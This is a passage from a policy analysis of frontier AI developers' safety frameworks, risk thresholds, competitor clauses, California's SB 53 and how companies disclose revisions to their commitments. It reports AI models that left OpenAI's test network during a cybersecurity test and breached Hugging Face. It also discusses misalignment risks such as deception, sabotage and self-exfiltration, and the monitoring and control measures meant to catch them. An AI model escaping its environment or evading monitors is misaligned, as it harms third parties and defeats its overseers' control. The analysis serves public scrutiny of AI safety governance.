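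Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Changing it is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether Google did so for that reason or because the threshold was inconvenient.

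Anthropic has stopped naming its tests in advance. Since October 2024 its policy has been to base its argument about a model's capabilities on all the evidence, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger too early. In the current version, Anthropic concedes that "one actor's view" of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

In the last step, the company again has to decide what risk is acceptable, this time by judging when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which predates its document for regulators, forbids releasing a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the proposed misuse safeguards but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Google's rule has the same gap. A model that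 reaches no threshold poses an acceptable risk by definition, and a model that does reach one is acceptable when Google assesses that safeguards have brought the risk "to an acceptable level".

Anthropic comes closest to stating what result developers should achieve. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its models. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee that it will, and it doesn't quantify "significantly".

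### What a risk threshold would look like

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the chance of a harm of a given size over a given period. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Both kinds of threshold are "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary", the description used in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about an expert survey and public consultation. But the same model can exceed one and not the other. A model that can help novices build weapons poses much less risk in fifty vetted laboratories than in an app with half a billion users, although its capability is the same.

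Suppose a developer decided to accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model would lead to an attack killing at least 1,000 people. To find out whether the model met this limit, the developer would need several estimates. Say that 20 people a year make a serious attempt at such an attack, and that a model without safeguards raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The added risk is then:

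20 × (0.001 − 0.00001) ≈ 0.02, or about 2% per year

Without safeguards, the added risk is about 1 in 50, twenty times the limit of 1 in 1,000. If safeguards block the model's help in 99% of cases, the risk falls to about 1 in 5,000 and the developer can release the model. If they block only 90%, the risk is about 1 in 500, twice the limit. The risk is also about 1 in 500 if the safeguards block 99% but 200 people make the attempt rather than 20.

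These figures are invented, but real ones would be little better. Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, and there is no record of past AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate a success rate. A tenfold error in either guess changes the decision. Safeguards are easier to measure, but attackers adapt, so a measured rate may be wrong within months.

Developers give similar reasons for not using such limits. Google DeepMind writes that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats structured safety arguments as an aspiration. The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

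Anthropic tried a numerical rule and later dropped it. Its first policy called for a buffer large enough that a model's effective computing power could increase sixfold without the model crossing a threshold that tests had missed. In a review of its first year under that policy, published in its change log, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had used rough predictions instead because its methods couldn't support confident ones, so it couldn't measure whether it was meeting this seemingly strict rule.

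The case against a single precise probability is therefore strong, but it is a weaker reason to publish no estimate at all. A company could give a range, list its assumptions and state which ones would change its decision. Readers could then argue about specific assumptions, such as the number of attackers or the strength of the filters. OpenAI's governance framework states that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but the public document contains no probabilities. It serves as the public summary that the Code requires, so the AI Office may have more information. Anthropic has described its new Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, as quantifying the risk from its deployed models. Its policy requires each report to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify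 it, but sets no level at which the risk must be judged unjustified.

### When a company can't rule a capability out

Tests of dangerous capabilities can show that a weak model is safe more easily than they can show that a strong model is dangerous. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. A model that answers nearly all of them might be able to, or it might fail at a step the questions didn't cover. As models improved, developers could no longer point to low scores to show that a model was safe, and they did not yet have proof that it was dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded with precautionary classification, in which a company applies the safeguards for a capability because it can't rule out that the model has it.

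On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold. Its policy at the time required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Anthropic had made that case for every earlier model but could no longer do so. Because the company had written this burden of proof into its policy in October 2024, it applied the protections before anyone had evidence of real attacks.

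Besides the constitutional classifiers described earlier, the ASL-3 protections against misuse have three other layers. Anthropic had planned them in October 2024:

- access controls, including exemptions from the filters for vetted users such as safety testers
- slower monitoring of completed conversations, in which a cheap model might flag suspicious cases for a stronger one
- a procedure for detecting new jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers against them

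ASL-3 also covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic required more than one person to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that a thief would take longer to copy them and be easier to catch. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed this part of the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered, rather than only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic adopted it just before it would have had to meet the stricter standard.

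OpenAI took a similar approach that summer. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes OpenAI's reason for acting early, that it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs". OpenAI then treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July, and GPT-5 in August, without definitive evidence that either model had crossed the threshold. Its governance framework now describes this as a general practice, adopted "out of an abundance of caution". The framework also treats the result of any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them, which makes a capability harder to rule out.

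OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. It trained its models to refuse dangerous requests or answer them only in general terms. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned biology, and if it did, a reasoning model checked whether the answer would give dangerous help. The company could ban accounts that repeatedly sought such help. OpenAI has since summarised the programme as stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and additional security.

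These measures also hinder legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises "trusted-access pathways" for institutions with the mission, expertise and safeguards to use advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from its filters. Both companies can accept more refusals for ordinary customers as long as qualified people have another way to get access.

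Precautionary classification strengthened practice, by the standard set out at the start. The companies could have defended the narrower reading, that no threshold is crossed until evidence shows it is, and released both models with ordinary safeguards. No law in force at the time would have prevented this. The wording of the companies' own policies, particularly Anthropic's rule about the burden of proof, was part of the reason they took the precautionary reading, so voluntary commitments can constrain a company that intends to follow them.

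Developers have been less consistent outside biology. OpenAI extended the approach to cyber risks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covers much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

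The largest precautionary step so far came in August 2026 and concerned cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, "may" meet the company's Critical threshold, the level above High. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI moved Astra's work to more isolated systems and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. A separate incident, in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, had contributed to these decisions.

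A precaution that applies when a company can't rule out a capability gives no protection when the company wrongly believes it can. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

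### When a competitor releases first

Under precautionary classification, a company adds safeguards before it has proof that they are needed. Some frameworks also let a company drop or reduce safeguards because of what another company has done.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

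Google's clause is less conspicuous because it is part of the ordinary test of whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. In that test, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If similar models have few safeguards, Google writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if it protects the model at least as well as other developers protect similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise in these provisions to announce that it has relied on a competitor's conduct.

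Anthropic rewrote its policy most extensively. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that structure with two lists. The first contains the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic no longer promises to do on its own.

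In exchange, Anthropic accepted duties that the other two companies' clauses don't contain. If the absolute risk from systems like its own is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that rivals already pose.

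Anthropic's policy also has competitor clauses that raise safeguards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider a pause even then, but it does not commit to one.

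The main argument for these clauses, which also underlies Meta's "net new" test, is that an attacker whom one model refuses can turn to another. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Google similarly argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Another argument is that a company that would never actually pause while a rival overtook it is more honest if it publishes its real rule than if it leaves in place a promise it expects to break.

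There are also serious objections to judging a model by the risk it adds. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous models with weak filters. Each can truthfully argue that its model adds little risk, since attackers could use the other one. Neither then has a reason to strengthen its filters first, although the public would be much safer if both did. Anthropic's old commitment to an absolute level of risk at least gave one company a reason to improve first.

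The claim that a second model adds nothing is also often too strong. Attackers differ in which products they can get and how well they can jailbreak them, and an attacker with two models may be able to use each to correct the other's mistakes. The rival might also fix its model a month later, making the company that had relaxed its safeguards the easiest source of help. The people who judge whether a rival's model is comparable work for the company that gains from a quick release. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies.

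The clauses also partly weaken the protection of a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological threats against the tools available in 2021, so that gradual increases in capability still count. But if OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards because another company sells a similar model, its release decision depends on a comparison with today's market. Meta makes that comparison when deciding whether a model crosses the risk threshold in the first place.

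Such a clause is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the Seoul pledge. If a risk is intolerable without safeguards, a competitor's decision to impose it on the world doesn't obviously make it tolerable. A company could reply that it sets its own thresholds and that a footnote permits it to consider "other relevant risk factors". That probably defends the wording, but it leaves little of the promise not to release a model at all.

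The Code strengthens the objection because it requires signatories to determine whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. On a natural reading, a rival's weak filters don't change which risks stem from a developer's own model. The developer could answer that if an attacker would have caused the same harm with another product, the harm doesn't stem from its model in any useful sense. If a signatory ever relies on a competitor's conduct, the AI Office will have to choose between these readings, and unlike the public, it can demand the company's reasoning.

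So far, the clauses have weakened written commitments more clearly than conduct. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while less careful ones continue, had not yet arisen. It still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do.

OpenAI has since proposed a way to remove the need for such clauses. On 1 December 2026, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described a post by the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. All developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of agreed limits before building anything more capable, so no company would fall behind by pausing to show them. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have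 to show to pass it.

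## Safeguards promised in a company's own framework

Shared checks of the kind OpenAI proposed would need every leading developer to agree. Until they do, the safeguards a developer has to adopt are mostly the ones it chose and wrote into its own framework. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their frameworks.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Under SB 53, a developer's failure to follow its own framework is itself a violation, so the Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed or that the missing safeguard would have prevented harm. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a safeguard that was missing for three months might count as one violation or as about ninety, one for each day.

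In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares the maximum penalty with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and concludes that the penalty deters very little. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and has accused several companies of breaking them. The comparison supports the conclusion, though being found in breach could also damage a company's standing with customers and other regulators.

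Deciding what a framework requires is harder. When a statute is unclear, courts can look at the legislative record, but the defendant wrote the framework. A court could ask what the company intended, what an ordinary reader would understand, or which meaning best serves the act, which calls for liberal construction. Judges often read unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them, but in penalty cases they sometimes give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. No court appears to have chosen among these approaches for a safety framework, so where a framework is ambiguous, the company's legal duty is currently ambiguous too.

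SB 53's ban on misleading statements extends to a large developer's statements about its compliance with its framework. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies here too, but it doesn't cover the conduct itself. If a company sincerely and reasonably misreads its framework, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied, it could avoid a penalty for the announcement but still owe one for skipping the safeguard.

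### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after the act took effect, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a rating the company had given to no earlier model. High means that a model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

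OpenAI wasn't certain that the model could do either, but GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks. In the most realistic benchmark, a set of simulated networks, it solved 80% of the scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI therefore applied the High rating as a precaution, as it had in biology.

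A High rating is supposed to trigger tighter security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, help for cyber defenders, and safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model on a large scale internally, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

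OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse at length. In 1,375 hours of testing, red teamers found six jailbreaks that got past the main automated filter on every request in a test set. OpenAI decided that these did not block the release, and its internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards as a whole "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A breach of such a vague standard would be difficult to prove. The dispute arose from the requirement for misalignment safeguards, which was more specific.

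Near the end of the card, OpenAI noted that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and explained what it had meant.

| Source of the wording | When misalignment safeguards are due |
|---|---|
| The framework's list for High cyber capability, in Nolan's summary | When the company uses the model on a large scale internally |
| OpenAI's note, on the impression the framework could give | "for any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity", whatever the model's autonomy |
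| OpenAI's note, on its intended meaning | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently over long periods, and OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the company as "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI said it had concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. In Nolan's account, OpenAI argued about what the framework meant and did not claim that it had no legal force.

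The wording better supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's reading depends on a second condition, which the company promised to make "more explicit" in future versions. That suggests an ordinary reader would not have found it in the existing one. OpenAI also wrote in the card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", and mentioned no exception there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the relevant documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

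OpenAI's reading makes more sense as policy than as an interpretation of the text. The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research. Hacking skill removes one obstacle to that, but a model that loses track of its plan after twenty minutes is unlikely to succeed. Requiring both hacking skill and the ability to follow a long plan before adding costly safeguards is a reasonable rule, and OpenAI could have written it into the framework before the release.

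Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability and had to rely on "proxy evaluations", such as the benchmark TerminalBench. The card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate benchmark run by Irregular, a security company, and OpenAI could rule out that it matched a capable mid-career research engineer. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the field in completing tasks autonomously.

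None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that ability out, yet treated it as lacking autonomy because its proxy tests had not shown any. If OpenAI had applied the precautionary rule to both, the safeguards would probably have been required under either reading.

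A company has an incentive to conclude that its model lacks the capabilities that would require more safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that its old thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. OpenAI's judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex may have been reasonable too, but outsiders have little to check it against because the rule depends on an ability with no agreed test.

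There is less dispute about what OpenAI did. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, including all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it checked the model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that it therefore didn't prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. It also wrote that the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment, and that the company was speeding up work on better safeguards.

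This reading weakened practice by the standard set out at the start, because OpenAI used it to justify omitting a safeguard that the plain wording required. The harm may have been small if OpenAI was right about the model. The company also disclosed the problem in the card, which would help it show good faith if the state challenged its statements about compliance but wouldn't excuse the missing safeguard if a court preferred the plain reading.

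### What the Attorney General did

In February, a representative of California's Attorney General told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation, Nolan reported. As far as the public record shows, the state has not brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

California did sue OpenAI over something else, in a case that centres on the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and filed suit on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, and the opening paragraphs do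 not mention SB 53.

The choice of law may partly reflect the limits of SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's report that the July incident fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules. But if OpenAI had also failed to follow the framework it published under SB 53, that would be a separate violation, whether or not an attack followed.

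The older laws also offer different remedies from SB 53, which provides for a fine. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so it would have to prove 200 violations by both to collect as much as one maximum penalty under SB 53. But it is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

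The complaint still depends heavily on OpenAI's promises. It alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public with assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. The state has yet to prove these allegations. If its theory succeeds, a company's public assurances could have legal consequences in California even when they are not in its safety framework, and moving a promise from one document to another would give the company less protection.

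### The Critical threshold in July

The July break-in also raised a question about OpenAI's highest threshold. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that the company had not released. In Nolan's summary of the Preparedness Framework, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws and builds working exploits for them, without human help, across many well-defended real-world systems.
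- It devises and carries out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

At that point, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought so too on a plain reading, because the models had worked independently over a weekend, trying different attacks and combining several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

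Johnston also identified the best counterargument, which is that the first route requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it wasn't clear that those used in July qualified. A court or auditor might want to see the model take over the core of an operating system, for example. One attack on one company is also weak evidence of ability across many systems.

The second route fits the July events better. The models were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test, and they found their own way out of OpenAI's network and into another company's. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target by the framework's standard, or that the attack combined familiar techniques and so wasn't new. Both replies are plausible because the definition doesn't specify how strong the defences or how new the strategy must be.

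When Fortune asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, an OpenAI spokesperson did not say. The spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and said that OpenAI was reviewing it with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In August, OpenAI disclosed that Astra "may" meet the threshold and imposed stricter controls on its development. That was a serious response, but it did not establish whether a model had already met the threshold in July, when the duty to halt would have begun.

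In the wording Nolan quotes, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" safeguards and standards. This is a weaker duty than the one Calvin described, which was to implement safeguards before continuing development. A company could specify safeguards in a document within days, long before they worked, so the promised pause might be short. The framework separately requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI could not simply write a standard and ignore it.

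The July events also affect the February dispute. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, and the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were, since the condition OpenAI had relied on in February seemed to have been met. OpenAI might still argue that a hacking test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", but it would have more difficulty maintaining that its newest models lacked long-range autonomy.

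Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July. This may be partly because OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework in late May. If SB 53 now requires OpenAI to follow the newer framework instead, the law might not require it to keep the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt at Critical unless the newer framework repeats that promise. Anthropic's two documents raise the same problem.

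### How often companies rewrite their promises

SB 53 allows a developer to rewrite its framework at any time, so OpenAI could have avoided the February dispute by changing the sentence first. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" for that reason. He said the law requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and follow it, changing it as needed. How well a framework protects the public therefore depends partly on whether anyone notices the changes.

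In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how well companies disclose revisions to their safety frameworks. He collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 files in all, and whatever each company had published about its revisions. He then selected twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the newer text.

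The coders counted a commitment as materially changed if the revision altered its scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Changing "we will" to "we may" would count, but rewording a sentence without changing its force would not. The coders then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

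Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Under a strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes. Under a lenient standard, which also accepts an account that names the commitment or its general class without saying how it changed, they failed to identify 30%. About a third of the changes passed only the lenient standard, and a reader could have located these only by comparing the two texts, using the company's description as a guide.

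The examples show how much the quality of disclosure varies.

| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | What the company's account disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Will "continue to enable external research and government access" | A discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | Nothing about this change |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | AI progress accelerating, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Accelerating "from historical rates" | Definitions had been "sharpened" |
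| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | At least every twelve months | It was "adjusting" the schedule |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | "Do not release" a model at the High threshold | "Deploy with mitigations" | The full change |

Meta's entry is the most consequential of the four and also the most openly disclosed. A transparent revision can still be a large retreat.

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially across all twelve pairs, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. When the 173 new commitments are included, slightly under half of all material changes weakened, removed or relocated a promise. These counts don't measure whether the new commitments were worth as much as the old ones. The Future of Life Institute's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause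 development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Companies also reported weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. Under the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones in their accounts. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the general area of both kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to state the direction when a promise had become stronger. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to conceal anything. The people who write these accounts may find new measures more interesting to describe.

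### How far to trust the numbers

The study's main weakness is its coding. A Claude model did the first pass. Zhu then reviewed many of the results, wrote and applied the rules for disputed cases, and used more Claude models as a check. No other person coded the texts independently. Human coders would also have been preferable because Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied, though nothing in the results suggests that the models favoured it.

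The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less on whether the company had announced the change. When two additional models classified changes as announced, partly announced or silent, their agreement with Zhu's final codes was 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which is the distinction that separates the strict figure from the lenient one.

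The lenient figure fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure moved only from 67% to 64%. The strict figure falls further, to 49%, if a whole section of a framework counts as disclosed when the company announced any change within it. A cautious reader might conclude that companies leave roughly half to two-thirds of material changes without a clear description, and treat the 30% as a rough estimate.

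There is also no comparison group, and banks and drug companies may describe changes to their internal rules just as badly. The early signs for SB 53 aren't encouraging, but eight revisions are far too few to show whether the law helped. The strict rate was 60% across the three revisions completed before it took effect and 67% across the five completed after.

### What counts as a "material modification"

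SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing a revised framework and a justification applies only to a "material modification", which the act doesn't define. Zhu defines the term for individual commitments, but the act uses it for the framework as a whole. A company could therefore change one promise materially and argue that it had not materially modified a forty-page document.

That argument would be weak for a promise to pause development and stronger for Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions. Changes like Google's removal of "e.g. 2x" fall in between. Google could say the threshold stayed the same because the phrase was only an example. But the phrase was also the only number in the definition, and without it an outsider has much less basis for arguing that a model has crossed the threshold. A sensible test would be whether the change could alter what the company has to do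 about some model. No official has yet adopted this or any other test.

Even when a change is plainly material, the law requires a justification but not a list of what changed. A company could change forty commitments and explain in a paragraph only that it updated its framework to reflect new research, leaving readers to find the changes. The EU's Code requires slightly more, since signatories must describe how and why the framework changed in a changelog and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that a general description would satisfy both regimes, and proposes that companies list every material change and its direction.

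Such a list would take little work, since the company already has both versions. It would also have helped with xAI, whose precise promise gradually weakened. A week after xAI set its 50% limit on lying in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on the same test. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in models that act on their own. In June 2026, xAI replaced the number with general criteria that include "a margin of security".

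Zhu counted 44 material changes in that June revision and found no published explanation of it. If SB 53 covers xAI and Zhu did not overlook a published justification, the company's silence would be hard to reconcile with the 30-day rule. By contrast, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before the law took effect.

In March 2025, Meta changed the text of version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number, so a citation to version 1.1 from that spring could refer to either text. The new text removed "match or" from the description of which models it covered, so a model that only equaled the best available was no longer covered.

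In February 2026, OpenAI promised to make the condition about long-range autonomy explicit in future versions of its Preparedness Framework. When Zhu assembled his collection that September, the latest version was still from 2025, so for at least seven months the public text kept the wording that OpenAI had called ambiguous.

### Redlines and missing versions

Anthropic has the best record of disclosure for its Responsible Scaling Policy but a much poorer one for its other document. For five revisions of the policy, it published a redline, a copy with every insertion and deletion marked. No other company in Zhu's collection has done this. Zhu checked one of the redlined revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly describe two of them.

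A redline is not always enough, because it marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise and doesn't explain whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. It is also almost unreadable when a company restructures the whole document, which may be why Anthropic didn't publish one for its largest revision, version 3.0, which contained 86 material changes. Anthropic published an account of the revision that was more than 14,000 words long, and in it the company openly explained why it was giving up its unilateral promise to pause. Under the strict standard, however, Anthropic failed to identify 58 of the changes, including the removal of a commitment to maintain a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

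The other document is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. By July 2026 it had been through four versions. The current one includes a changelog and commits Anthropic to justifying any material update within 30 days, closely following the statute. But when Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, they were no longer on the site that hosts the framework.

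SB 53 requires a developer to publish its modified framework but doesn't expressly require it to keep the old one online. As a result, readers have only Anthropic's own summary of what changed in the framework that the law makes binding, although they can check every word that changed in five revisions of its voluntary policy. In the entry for March 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models" and added early tiers for harmful manipulation, but not whether the revised tiers became stricter or more lenient. If Anthropic uses the same document for the EU, the AI Office can find out, since it receives each update. California's Attorney General could presumably demand the earlier texts, but anyone else would need to have saved a copy.

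## New model, deployment and internal use

Company safety frameworks, pledges and laws apply only to certain models, and usually only after an event such as a release. A company that reads their scope narrowly enough doesn't have to run any test or file any report, so it never has to argue about what red teaming or systemic risk means.

### Which models, and when

| Text | Models covered | Event that triggers the main duties | Who decides whether a model is covered |
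|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | More powerful than the "current industry frontier" | A significant public release | The company |
| White House, September 2023 | More powerful than the company's own best model | A significant public release | The company |
| AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designated | Placing on the EU market | The company at first, then the Commission |
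| SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Deploying a new or "substantially modified" model | The company, unless the state sues |
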